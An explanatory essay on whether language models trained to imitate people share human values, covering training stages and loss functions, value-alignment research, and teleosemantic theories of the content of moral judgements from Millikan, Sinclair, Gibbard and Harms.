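# Do AI systems trained to imitate people share the values that people express?

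## What would it mean for an AI system to share a human value?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, an ability it acquires mainly by learning to predict text that people wrote. It learns to write value statements, which are sentences that call something good, bad, right, wrong or worth doing. Suppose a person writes "Cruelty to animals is wrong" in a letter to a newspaper, and a model writes the same sentence when asked about bullfighting. Most people would say that the letter-writer holds a value, but they disagree about whether the model holds it too. The disagreement matters in practice because one plan for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want and intend, is to train systems to imitate people in the hope that they will learn people's values as well as their words.

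"Sharing a value" can mean at least three things. First, the letter-writer's sentence and the model's might share a meaning, in that both condemn cruelty to animals. Second, the internal states behind the sentences might share their content, which is what a state is about and how it represents that thing. In the letter-writer, this state is a value judgement, the state of mind that a sincere value statement expresses. Third, the states might share a motivational role, the part a state plays in bringing about choices and actions. The letter-writer's judgement makes her pay more for free-range eggs and step in when a neighbour beats a dog. A model that shared this role would have a state that steered its choices in a similar way, for instance when a farm let it handle the orders for cages and feed.

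These come apart in ordinary life. A translator who renders a Spanish witness's words as "Cruelty to animals is wrong" produces an English sentence with its full meaning, and may have no opinion about animals at all. An actor in the part of a country vet speaks the line with feeling every night. The vet in the play acts on it, too; the actor may go home and bet on dogfights. Then there is the man who knows perfectly well that cruelty to animals is wrong, would say so sincerely if anyone asked, and kicks the dog regardless. Philosophers call him an amoralist. He seems to have the judgement, with the right content, and none of the motivation. (Some philosophers reply that a judgement with no pull on conduct is only a belief about what other people condemn.)

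A person can also have a restraint or a moral belief without expressing it. A toddler who puts down a stone instead of throwing it at a cat is restrained by something she can't yet put into words. A farmhand can think a practice cruel for thirty years and never say so. Someone who cannot bear the sight of blood may leave animals unharmed as reliably as the letter-writer does, but because of an aversion to blood that has nothing to do with wrongness. Evidence for one kind of sharing is therefore not automatically evidence for another. A fluent essay on animal welfare is good evidence about what its sentences mean, but it doesn't show that the writer holds the value, because the translator could have written it too.

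### How a model comes to write the sentence

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, the program draws one of them, adds it to the run and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, usually billions of adjustable numbers, and training consists in adjusting these. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the measure of error (the "loss") is:

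L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t of a real text, p is the probability the model gave that token based on all the tokens before it, and the sum runs over every position. Each token adds a penalty to L, and the penalty is larger when the model gave that token a lower probability. If we treat each word of the letter-writer's sentence as one token for simplicity, a model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.5 after "Cruelty to animals is" gets a penalty of about 0.7 at that position, and a model that gives it 0.05 gets about 3. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers L.

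As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The loss uses a logarithm to turn that product into a sum, so the model with the lowest loss is the one that makes the texts people wrote most probable.

L has no term for truth, sincerity or approval, so an ethics textbook, a villain's speech in a novel and a leaflet for a cockfight all count the same way. A model that predicts well will assign "wrong" a high probability as a continuation in the textbook and a lower one in the leaflet. Engineers call a model at this stage a base model, and it continues documents without keeping to any one voice. In Lambert's example, a base model from Meta continued the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then went on to the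 governor of Florida, a gambling statute and the calendar for 2009.

Developers of the leading commercial models publish little about how they train them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fullest public accounts, for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers first pretrained the models on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. They then used another 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and 50 or 100 billion more to get the models used to long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine. The developers deliberately included example instructions and worked reasoning in the 100-billion-token mix, so even the base model did not learn only from what people had written on the web.

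In the next stage, the model is trained with the same loss to imitate chosen example answers. Developers collect prompts with the answers they want, separate the user's turns from the assistant's with special tokens, and train the model to predict the answers. After this, the model mostly writes as one character, a helpful assistant, and "Cruelty to animals is wrong" appears as that character's opinion. Early recipes used around 10,000 examples, mostly from human writers. The Olmo 3 recipe uses 2.1 million, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). Lambert reports that answers from stronger models have largely replaced human ones at this stage. The assistant's sentence about animals may therefore copy one from an earlier model, which had learned it from people.

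In feedback training the model writes answers and judges rate them. Typically a judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such picks, and then adjust the language model to score well with it. The quantity they maximise is:

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score r that the reward model gives to an answer y to a prompt x. The second is a penalty, in which D_KL measures how far the probabilities of the model in training, π, have moved from those of a saved earlier copy, π_ref, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A popular shortcut skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one; the Olmo 3 recipe does this with 150,000 pairs. An AI model can also compare the answers in place of a person. Lambert estimates that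 a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model picks the answer that better fits a principle from a written list.

Task reinforcement replaces the judge with an automatic check. If the question is the sum of all primes below 20, a short program looks for 77 in the answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, the program runs tests. The model tries each problem several times, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more probable. This cycle sometimes repeats hundreds of times on the same problems. Several developers of reasoning models have also dropped the penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier copy. The check doesn't test what the model says about dogs or bulls, but the training changes the same parameters that produce the sentence about cruelty.

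Only part of this training is imitation in the fairly strict sense used in machine learning, where it means training a system to reproduce the recorded behaviour of a demonstrator. This is also known as behaviour cloning. Pretraining counts because, as *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) points out, its loss matches the classic cloning loss. Training on example answers also counts, and *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) treats "imitation learning" as another name for it. Feedback training and task reinforcement don't count, because the model produces its own answers and a score determines which become more probable. In Lambert's account, feedback indicates what a better answer looks like without supplying one to copy.

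Both of these later stages start from a model trained to imitate. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes most language model training as imitation learning, and adds that imitation sets the starting conditions for feedback training. Some methods are mixed cases. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers, a scorer selects the best ones, and the model is then trained to reproduce them. In on-policy distillation, which several recent training recipes use, the model writes its own answer and is trained to match a teacher model's probabilities at each token, so it imitates another model.

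### What alignment researchers count as a value

Most research on "value alignment" has not settled what a value is. *Understanding the process of human AI value alignment*, a review of 172 articles, found that the phrase is used imprecisely and often refers to matching a system's behaviour to people's desires. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used a list of questions to review 94 papers from 2016 to 2024. By their count, 79% neither defined nor described values, yet 90% treated values as measurable and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them.

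Those figures are uncertain. The readers agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, but a standard score that corrects for chance agreement was only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample was also built from citations to four well-known papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so preferences were likely to feature heavily. The general picture is still hard to dismiss, and it matters for the three kinds of sharing. When a rater prefers one answer about bullfighting to another, the record shows which answer they chose but not whether they cared about the bull, the grammar or the tone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values, roughly the descriptive meaning that a word like "cruel" has and a ranking lacks.

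Newer studies look for values in what models write. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's answer to a subjective question. They took 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, kept the 308,210 that called for more than facts, and had Claude label the values expressed in its answers. This produced 3,307 labels, of which "helpfulness" and "professionalism" were the most common. Human reviewers found that the labels fit the conversations 98.8% of the time.

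That checks whether the labels fit the text, and the researchers make no larger claim for it. They say they judge from observable responses, not intrinsic properties of the model, and that conversations alone cannot fully determine underlying values. When comparing Claude with its users, they included values that Claude's answers only implied, but to protect privacy, they counted users' values only when stated outright. A "shared" value in this data set is therefore a match between two labels assigned by different standards.

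Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, define AI values as behavioural traits that a model can express in its output. They chose this definition because psychological questionnaires presuppose an agent with coherent preferences about the world, and the results are hard to interpret or to express in a chat. Traits in text are easier to train and test, but they are not always easy to recognise. When human annotators checked examples that a model had labelled, they confirmed "violence" in 99% of cases and "empathy" in 38%, perhaps because people expect a chatbot to sound empathetic and notice only when it overdoes it.

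Other papers define values more broadly than they measure them. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) adopts psychologists' notion of values as abstract principles that hold across situations and indicate what people find important, but it scores how strongly a passage of text expresses them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, define a model's values as the "latent and stable preference structure" that its subjective judgements reflect. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The advanced models clustered tightly, outside the range of the human groups. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models do have values of their own, which wording can influence but not easily displace. The stable centre in a model's answers is a real finding, but an actor who always played the same role would also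 be expected to give stable answers.

A model's answer about bullfighting can therefore be labelled "animal welfare" even if the model is like the translator, the actor or the amoralist. We can't tell from the label whether any state behind the answer is about animals, or whether that state would make a difference to the order for cages.

### Three families of theory

Closing that gap requires a theory of what gives an internal state its content and what makes that state a value judgement. Philosophers have proposed three main kinds.

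According to teleosemantics, what a state represents depends on proper functions. A thing's proper function is the effect that led to its selection or copying and explains why things of its kind still exist, as pumping blood explains why there are hearts. Representation therefore depends on causal history. To determine what a model's state represents, we would need to know which texts, ratings and checks shaped it, and which of its effects caused training to keep it.

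Later training can complicate such a history. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started reworking it for children. They think WD-40 is still a product for displacing water, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because nobody has redesigned it for that use. They argue that models are more like Play-Doh because developers further optimise them for answering questions and giving advice. They leave aside whether models understand what they write.

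According to functionalism, a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its links to other states. A system's history matters only through its effect on how the system is organised now. A functionalist would want to find the state inside the model that becomes active when the model condemns cruelty, see what else activates it, and then strengthen or suppress it to test whether the model's choices change as well as its sentences.

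According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour as a whole, even if no single inner part corresponds to each of them. On this view, conversation records like those of Huang and colleagues are the right kind of evidence, but an interpretationist would want to see how the model behaves in a much wider range of situations, including when sparing the animals costs money, when the user clearly hopes for the opposite answer, and when the task is to order cages and nobody has mentioned cruelty.

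## What do human value judgements mean if content depends on function?

The teleosemantic test requires a model's state to match the letter-writer's, so we first need to know what her judgement represents. That takes a general account of how functions give states their content, and an account of what judgements such as "Cruelty to animals is wrong" are for. Philosophers who largely agree on the general account disagree widely about these judgements. Some think the letter-writer is describing a fact, while others doubt that she is describing anything.

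### Functions that can fail

The philosopher Ruth Millikan set out the idea of a proper function in her 1984 book, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a shorter definition with two branches. On the main branch, which covers hearts, a thing has the function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and exists partly because they did F. On the second branch, a thing gets its function from whatever made it. If a device has the function F and normally does F by producing things of a certain sort, then those products have the function F too. Millikan calls these functions "derived".

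In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) illustrates derived functions with the chameleon. A mechanism in its skin matches its colour to its surroundings, and each resulting colouring has the function of hiding the animal, even if no chameleon has ever looked exactly like that. In the same way, a belief that nobody has held before can have a function because the mechanisms that form beliefs have functions.

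Natural selection is only one of the processes that can supply the history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that various authors also allow functions that come from learning, conditioning and the copying of pieces of culture. If a rat keeps pressing a lever because pressing has brought food, its habit has a function. Words have functions because people copy them. In Millikan's account, speakers keep using a word in a certain pattern because it has often enough had the effect they wanted on hearers, and hearers keep responding as expected because they have often enough benefited. "Wrong" has survived in English through many exchanges of this kind. A liar may use a word for another purpose without changing its function in the language.

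Something can have a function in this sense even if it rarely or never performs it. The eyeblink reflex goes off many times for every time it keeps grit out of an eye, but those rare successes explain why we have it. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and a can opener that has never opened a can is still a can opener. Resemblance isn't enough to give something a function, since a piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one.

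This is Millikan's main reason for looking to history. If a thing's function depends on what it can do now, we have no good way to put the broken can opener in the same category as the working ones. The philosopher Robert Cummins defines a function as what a part contributes to a larger system, which fits much of what scientists say. But by that definition, clouds arguably have the function of making rain as part of the water cycle, even though they have no purpose. Millikan's own definition implies that an exact double of a person, formed by accident, would have no functions at all, which many people find hard to accept.

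The history that determines a function can be recent, as in the Play-Doh example. Penguins' flippers descend from limbs that were for flying, but on some accounts functions depend on recent selection, so flippers don't count as failed wings. A function in this sense also isn't a moral requirement. When we say that a heart is "supposed to" pump, we state a fact about where hearts came from, and it doesn't follow that anyone ought to keep one beating.

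### How a function fixes content

Millikan borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe to separate two kinds of content. A list of groceries can be an inventory or a shopping list. If an inventory doesn't match what is in the bag, the list is at fault. If a shopping list doesn't match, the fault lies with what is in the bag. The inventory has descriptive content, and the shopping list has directive content. Sinclair (2012), in *Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements*, states three schemas that connect functions with content of these kinds:

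- Input-based: a state has the descriptive content p if its function is to indicate p.
- Output-based: a state has the descriptive content p if its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it (its "consumers") in fulfilling their own functions, and p is the Normal condition for their doing so.
- Directive: a state has the directive content p if its function is to bring it about that p.

Millikan calls conditions "Normal", with a capital letter, if we would have to mention them to explain how things of this kind did their job in the past cases that account for their survival. Normal conditions can be rare. Artiga's example in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* is that a sperm cell needs an egg to perform its function, and hardly any sperm cell meets one. "Indicate" also has a strong and a weak sense. In the strong sense, a state that indicates p never occurs without p,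 while in the weak sense the two only have to occur together reliably in the relevant surroundings.

Take a toad that sees a fly and shoots out its tongue. Somewhere between eye and tongue there is an internal state that varies with the direction of the fly. On the input-based schema, we ask what the system that produces this state has the function of responding to. If the answer is food in that direction, then that is what the state describes. (Whether the answer is food, or only small dark moving things, is a well-known difficulty.)

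The output-based schema starts instead with the state's consumer, the mechanism that drives the tongue. Its function is to get food into the toad's mouth. Snapping has done that only when there was food where the tongue went, so the state describes food as being there. If a child rolls a bead past the toad and it snaps, the state is false. This is the right result. On a cruder theory, where a state represents whatever causes it, the toad's state would be about flies or beads, and the toad could never make a mistake. The directive content is that the toad gets food, because bringing that about is the snapping mechanism's function.

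A hen that finds grain makes a particular call, and her chicks run over and eat. Suppose, with Millikan, that hens still make the call only because it has this effect on chicks. By the directive schema, the call directs chicks to come and eat. Running to the hen has fed chicks only when there was food where she stood, so by the output-based schema the call also describes food as being there. The input-based schema gives the same description if the mechanism that produces the call has the function of responding to food.

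A belief usually has more than one consumer. In Millikan's example, someone who believes that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can use that belief to stay dry, or to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. These uses have different functions, but both depend on there being an umbrella in the closet, so the belief has a single descriptive content.

### Representations that describe and direct at once

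Millikan calls states like the hen's call "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. Such a state is more than a description plus a directive, because the animal doesn't have to combine the two before it acts. The call directly causes the chick to walk over, and where the chick goes depends on where the hen is. The chick doesn't form the belief that there is food over there, consult its desire to eat and infer that it should walk across. Millikan thinks pure descriptions and pure directives evolved later, because an animal can use them only if it can combine facts with goals.

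Millikan suspects that people have kept some pushmi-pullyu representations. An intention to travel on Friday leads someone to catch the train and also lets her plan around being away. A parent who tells a child "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is reporting what people do and getting the child to do it. She suggests that people grasp many social norms this way, as descriptions and directions at once, and that societies might fall apart if they didn't.

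Millikan's most tentative example, words such as "rude" and "glorious", is also the closest to the letter-writer's sentence. These words seem both to describe a thing and to prescribe an attitude towards it. She proposes that they stay in use because, often enough, hearers who inspect the thing for themselves have that attitude anyway. "Cruelty" is plausibly such a word. If so, it prescribes an attitude in the letter-writer's sentence before the word "wrong" appears.

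Artiga argues that Millikan's definition of a representation makes every representation pushmi-pullyu, meaning that it both describes and directs. On her theory, every representation stands between something that produces it and something that consumes it. Explaining how the consumer has performed its function always requires mentioning some condition, so every representation describes that condition. Every representation is also supposed to make its consumer do something, since otherwise it would be no help, so every representation directs that effect. This conclusion conflicts with Millikan's view that many human beliefs only describe and many desires only direct. It also removes a main attraction of the pushmi-pullyu idea, that two-sided signals might help explain how purely directive states arose.

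An obvious answer is that a belief isn't tied to any one effect. The umbrella belief may lead someone to fetch the umbrella, stop looking for it or thank Susan. Artiga responds with the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn of danger. Imagine that some beavers reacted by hiding, some by fleeing and some by attacking the predator. The slap would still mean danger, because all of these reactions have helped beavers only when danger was near. But to reach that conclusion we had to pick out a definite set of reactions, and the slap is then supposed to produce one of them.

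Millikan has replied that this argument misunderstands her position and leaves out parts of her theory that are incompatible with its conclusion. In her 1995 paper, she already counted a representation as directive when its function is to guide its users to produce the condition that would satisfy it, as a blueprint guides builders. Artiga's principle, by contrast, requires only that the representation be supposed to have some effect. The umbrella belief has effects, but its function isn't to make sure that the closet contains an umbrella.

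That may not be enough, because what the hen's call describes also differs from what it directs chicks to do, and Artiga could say the same of the umbrella belief. But Artiga also allows that a flexible state may have much less definite directive content than a rigid one, which narrows the dispute. If the umbrella belief directs anything, it is something like "do whatever an umbrella in the closet would help with", whereas the hen's call directs chicks to a place. Whichever of them is right, we can ask how closely a value judgement is tied to a particular kind of action.

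### What moral judgements are for

The letter-writer's judgement is a moral one, the kind of value judgement these philosophers have discussed most. Sinclair draws on several earlier writers to propose that moral judgements have the function of co-ordinating people's actions and feelings for mutual benefit.

Animals that live in groups face problems with several workable solutions. Suppose the members of a group pick parasites off one another. Ten minutes a day leaves them mobile enough to avoid predators, which suits members who resist parasites well. Two hours a day suits members who are prone to parasites but good at fighting off predators. Either arrangement is better for everyone than no grooming at all. Natural selection can settle a group on one pattern, but it takes generations, and people run into new problems of this kind all the time. They can push one another towards a pattern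 by attacking, gossiping or refusing to help, but all of these take effort or carry risk. Signalling a readiness to do them takes less effort and carries less risk. In Sinclair's account, people who call an act wrong are signalling this readiness and taking a position in a negotiation about how everyone is to behave.

A moral judgement can play this role only if it influences the behaviour of the person who makes it, since otherwise stating it wouldn't help others co-ordinate with her. She must also be willing to state it in discussion, or it couldn't influence others. The letter-writer meets both conditions, since she pays more for free-range eggs and writes to the newspaper.

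Sinclair acknowledges that this account assumes that morality is an evolutionary adaptation, that a single kind of effect explains the whole practice, and that judgements of wrongness, goodness and so on contribute to that effect in their own ways. In support, Sinclair notes that even isolated populations make moral judgements, and that children learn to make them with little formal teaching. The assumption about evolution is the easiest to relax, because social learning can also give a practice a function.

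The assumption of a single effect is more open to doubt. Sinclair concedes that judgements of fairness seem to fit the account better than judgements about courage or self-respect. Concern for animals may fit even less well, since animals have nothing to offer in a negotiation.

If Sinclair is right about the function of moral judgements, it follows that their content is directive. A judgement that an act is wrong has the function of producing a stable pattern in which nobody does the act, everybody disapproves of it, and everybody disapproves of anyone who doesn't disapprove. Sinclair sums this up as "Stop it! Disapprove of it! Disapprove of those who fail to disapprove!" The letter-writer's judgement therefore directs people to stop being cruel to animals and to think badly of anyone who doesn't mind the cruelty. Her judgement can have this function even though her remote ancestors made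 no judgements about battery farms. Sinclair argues similarly that the first judgement that cloning is wrong had a derived function, because it came from a general habit of moral judgement that already had a function.

### Whether they also describe something

The philosopher Allan Gibbard told much the same evolutionary story in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). He used it to argue that normative judgements, including moral ones, are not natural representations of a subject matter. In the passage that Sinclair quotes, Gibbard says that the mechanisms behind these judgements exist to co-ordinate what is in one person's head with what is in another's. He recognised that a state might co-ordinate individuals partly by matching some fact, as a bee's dance sends other bees to nectar by indicating where it is. But he could find no kind of fact that judgements would have had to match in order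 to co-ordinate our ancestors.

Sinclair suggests that moral judgements are about whether a pattern of behaviour benefits the people who take part in it. A group that wants quick agreement about sex might decide to condemn whatever Anna condemns. If Anna condemns all sex, the members agree perfectly, but many of their desires go unsatisfied and the population plummets. Their judgements have failed, because their function was to produce co-ordination that benefits everyone, and agreement alone isn't enough for that. Moral judgements can succeed only if people tend to call an act wrong when it belongs to a harmful pattern.

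On the input-based schema, the judgement that an act is wrong has the function of indicating that the act belongs to a mutually disadvantageous pattern. The output-based schema gives the judgement the same content. The judgement's consumers are the mechanisms that make people avoid the act and speak against it, and these have produced beneficial patterns only when the act did belong to a disadvantageous one. People don't have to be right most of the time, so long as they were right in the cases that explain why the practice survived.

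The Anna example shows that moral judgements need some sensitivity to benefit, but not that they need it for every problem. For some problems, such as which side of the road to drive on, any agreement will do. Until people settle on a side, there is no fact about which side is harmful, so a judgement can't indicate one. Gibbard's view suits problems like this, while Sinclair's suits problems where some agreements are much worse than others.

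Sinclair concludes that moral judgements are pushmi-pullyu representations. The letter-writer's judgement means roughly "cruelty to animals is part of a mutually disadvantageous pattern; stop it!" On this view, the description and the command are inseparable in the letter-writer's thinking, so she doesn't reach her judgement by combining a belief about harmful patterns with a wish to avoid them. There is little support for this claim. Sinclair adapts Millikan's description of the chicks and assumes that a moral judgement leads to action just as directly. Assuming such a direct link is reasonable for chicks but bold for adult humans, and the amoralist's calm agreement that cruelty is wrong counts against it.

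The proposed description would probably surprise the letter-writer, who thinks she is writing about what happens to animals. A teleosemanticist can reply that people can recognise water without knowing its chemistry, and that they may similarly not know what gives their thoughts their content. The judgement is also still about animals, because it classifies cruelty to them as part of the harmful pattern.

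It is less clear that the animals' suffering could make the judgement true. For Sinclair, a pattern is beneficial when it satisfies the desires of the people who take part in it, so cruelty to animals counts as disadvantageous if enough people mind it. In a society where people wanted cheap eggs and didn't mind the cruelty, the letter-writer's judgement could be false no matter how badly the hens lived.

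### What this does to descriptivism and expressivism

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral judgements describe moral features of the world. Descriptivists think they do. On their view, the letter-writer's judgement represents cruelty to animals as wrong, just as a belief might represent it as common. Expressivists deny this and hold that her judgement is moral because of its directive content, which concerns how people are to act and feel.

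Descriptivists point out that moral sentences have the grammar of descriptions and can appear in "if" clauses, and expressivists point to the link between moral judgement and motivation. Sinclair objects that neither side has explained why only descriptions should have that grammar, or why a description couldn't motivate action. A general theory of what makes a mental state descriptive is a better place to start.

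Neither descriptivists nor their opponents win outright when Sinclair applies a theory that ties content to function. Descriptivists need descriptive content that is moral, but the schemas provide descriptive content about co-operation. Someone who understood all the words could agree that an act belongs to a mutually disadvantageous pattern and still deny that it is wrong, a kind of test that goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore. A descriptivist might reply that wrongness just is membership of such a pattern, as water is H₂O. Sinclair answers that the dispute is about what judgements mean, and that even philosophers who accept this identity agree that "wrong" and "belongs to a mutually disadvantageous pattern" differ in meaning.

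Expressivists get roughly the directive content they wanted. But they also claim that moral judgements have no moral descriptive content, and the schemas can't show that, because each schema gives a sufficient condition for a state to have a certain content. A state that meets the condition could have other contents as well.

Sinclair therefore looks for another way that moral judgements might come to describe things. Teleosemanticists already need another way to explain the content of thoughts about unicorns, because no unicorn ever contributed to anyone's success. A common answer is that complex concepts get their content from simpler ones. On this view, a thought is about a unicorn because it has inferential links to thoughts about four-legged things and horned things.

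It is hard to see how a dossier could produce the idea of wrongness. Moral content is supposed to have a force that people can't simply ignore, but combining plain descriptions doesn't seem to give them that force, since someone can learn that an act is painful or deadly and not care. Adding directive ingredients doesn't seem to help, because it is unclear how a connection with orders could create a new description. Sinclair allows that a descriptivist might yet meet these challenges, but concludes that for now they give us reason to lean towards expressivism.

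### Whether they can be true

Harms (1999), in *The Evolution of Normative Systems*, uses Millikan's theory to argue that moral statements can be objectively true. His first example is the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and pythons. Vervets that hear the leopard call run up the nearest tree. The call is true when a leopard is dangerously close, because those are the situations in which running up a tree has benefited vervets. This history alone gives the call its truth conditions, without the monkeys needing anything like a sentence, and Harms sees no reason why a moral feeling couldn't get truth conditions in the same way.

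Some evolved mechanisms exist to keep others working. Following the biologist Robert Trivers, Harms supposes that people first evolved warm feelings that favoured co-operation, that cheats took advantage of them, and that moral anger then evolved to keep the cheats in check. Harms writes the design rule of a mechanism as a set of pairs:

(condition, process)

Each pair records a process that selection favoured in that condition. The rule fails when the condition holds and the process doesn't occur:

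condition and not-process

The function of moral anger is to occur when the rule for co-operation fails in this way, so the anger is true when there is such a failure. When someone says "That's wrong", the words stand in for the anger. Emotivists, the forerunners of today's expressivists, held that moral statements express feelings. Harms thinks they were right about this but wrong to infer that the feelings couldn't be true.

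On this account, "wrong" has as many meanings as there are enforcing mechanisms behind it. Driving on the wrong side of the road may be wrong because it is stupid, endangers others and breaks a convention, and each of these reasons could correspond to a separate mechanism. The letter-writer's sentence, "Bullfighting is wrong", would then be ambiguous. If her revulsion comes from a mechanism that enforces care for helpless creatures, her judgement is true whenever someone fails to give that care. If it comes from one that enforces whatever rules a community has adopted, her judgement could be true in a town that has banned bullfighting and false in a town that celebrates it.

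Only evidence can show which mechanism, if either, lies behind people's concern for animals, and Harms warns that plausible evolutionary histories are far too easy to invent. The objectivity is also limited, because although no culture can change the standards that evolution has built in, people share those standards only to the extent that they share ancestors.

Joyce (2001), in *Moral Realism and Teleosemantics*, pointed out that Harms's case for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, is conditional on morality being a product of natural selection. Joyce is an error theorist, so he thinks that moral judgements describe the world as containing moral facts and that it contains none. Teleosemantics can accommodate this position through the dossier account, which Sinclair credits partly to Joyce. Suppose the idea of wrongness includes the idea of a reason that binds everyone, whatever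 they want. If there are no such reasons, the letter-writer's judgement has moral content but is false, much as it would be false to call any animal a unicorn. Anyone who takes this view would still have to explain where the idea of a binding reason gets its content, and so would face Sinclair's challenge again.

Realists sometimes say that moral judgements evolved because they tracked moral facts. Sinclair rejects this because co-ordination explains the practice with fewer assumptions, and because nobody has clearly explained how tracking moral facts would have helped our ancestors to reproduce. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) answers the objection about assumptions by arguing that people who think moral facts are an unnecessary extra already had that reason to doubt them before evolution came up. Similarly, someone who doubts that angels exist gains no new argument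 by pointing out that a world where our beliefs track angels contains more things than one where they don't. And if moral facts are only social facts of a kind that everyone accepts, the realist adds nothing extra.

This last reply fits Sinclair's account rather well, because Sinclair accepts that moral judgements indicate which patterns of behaviour benefit people. A realist who identifies wrongness with facts of that sort can accept Sinclair's whole history of moral judgement, and would disagree only about whether a judgement with that history has moral content.

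### The standard for a model

A model that writes "Cruelty to animals is wrong" meets the teleosemantic standard for sharing the judgement only if the sentence comes from an internal state with the right kind of history, which training would have to supply. Training isn't selection in the strictest sense, because it adjusts one set of parameters rather than producing generations of models. But some philosophers, including Justin Garson, argue that a process can create functions without making copies, by keeping some things and discarding others. Learning in the brain may work this way.

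If training can create functions, the directive half of the standard requires training to have strengthened the state because the state helped to reduce cruelty to animals or to make people disapprove of that cruelty. The descriptive half depends on whose account we use. For Sinclair, the mechanisms that use the state must have done their job in training because the acts the model condemned belonged to mutually disadvantageous patterns. For Harms, those acts must have broken a rule that the state has the function of enforcing. For Gibbard, the standard may have no descriptive half.

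Suppose developers train a model to handle a farm's orders and raise its score when the hens have fewer injuries. Training strengthens a state that steers the orders away from cramped cages. This state would have something close to the directive content of the letter-writer's judgement, at least about hens, even if the model never wrote a sentence about them. Now suppose training instead strengthened a state because it made "wrong" more probable after "Cruelty to animals is", or because raters liked the answers it led to. The function of that state would be to produce the word or the rating. It might also improve the order for cages, but only by accident.

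One bad order wouldn't show that the model lacked the judgement. If the price of cages outweighed a state with the right history, that state would still have its function, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. The same may be true of the amoralist's judgement when he kicks the dog.

If Sinclair is right about people, the state must also both describe and direct. A model could instead have two separate states, one that registers which acts people condemn and another that directs it to write what readers will like. Together, they could produce every sentence about animals that the letter-writer would write, but they would not affect an order for cages that nobody was going to read.

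## Do value sentences written by a model keep their human meaning?

A model could write the same sentence as the letter-writer without having any of her internal states. Whether the two sentences would mean the same thing depends partly on what "wrong" means in English, since neither the model nor the letter-writer invented the word. If the model's sentence has no meaning, it can't be true or false, and it can't contradict a bullfighting fan. A reader who took it as a condemnation of cruelty would be mistakenly reading meaning into it, as people do with tea leaves.

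Marks can look like a sentence without meaning anything. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant whose trail across a beach happens to look like a line of writing. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues think language models are in much the same position as the ant. They call the models "stochastic parrots" because they string words together by probability without any grasp of meaning.

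### Meaning that comes from the language

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful even if the model has no thoughts. He doubts that pretraining gives a model's internal states any content, because the training task concerns only how words relate to other words. A model would do just as well at predicting an artificial language whose words stood for nothing. This would make the outputs meaningless only if a sentence needed a matching thought in whoever produced it, which Grindrod denies. A speaker uses words that already have meanings, even though thoughts may have to get their content without help from a language.

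The assumption comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that what sentences mean is ultimately determined by what speakers intend. Grindrod borrows a reply from the philosopher Emma Borg. Intentions may explain how a convention began, when somebody meant something by a sound and other people understood, but that doesn't mean everyone who later follows the convention needs the same intention.

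Grindrod then applies two theories of linguistic meaning. The philosopher Gareth Evans thought that a community keeps a body of information about each name. "Producers" deal directly with the person or thing named and can add to this information. "Consumers" only pick it up from others, as everyone alive now does with Aristotle, but they still use the name in the fullest sense. Grindrod suggests that models are consumers of every name they use. Their ability to answer questions about a name, rephrase the answers and expand on them is good evidence that they have stored the information. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this requirement, so Evans might not have counted models as consumers.

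Millikan's theory requires even less of the speaker. Each new use of a word has the proper function of the family of uses it was copied from, even when it doesn't perform that function. She holds that a declarative sentence has the function of producing a true belief in the hearer, even when nobody is listening. Unlike the ant's trail, a model's words are copies, because the model learned them from texts in which people were using them for a purpose.

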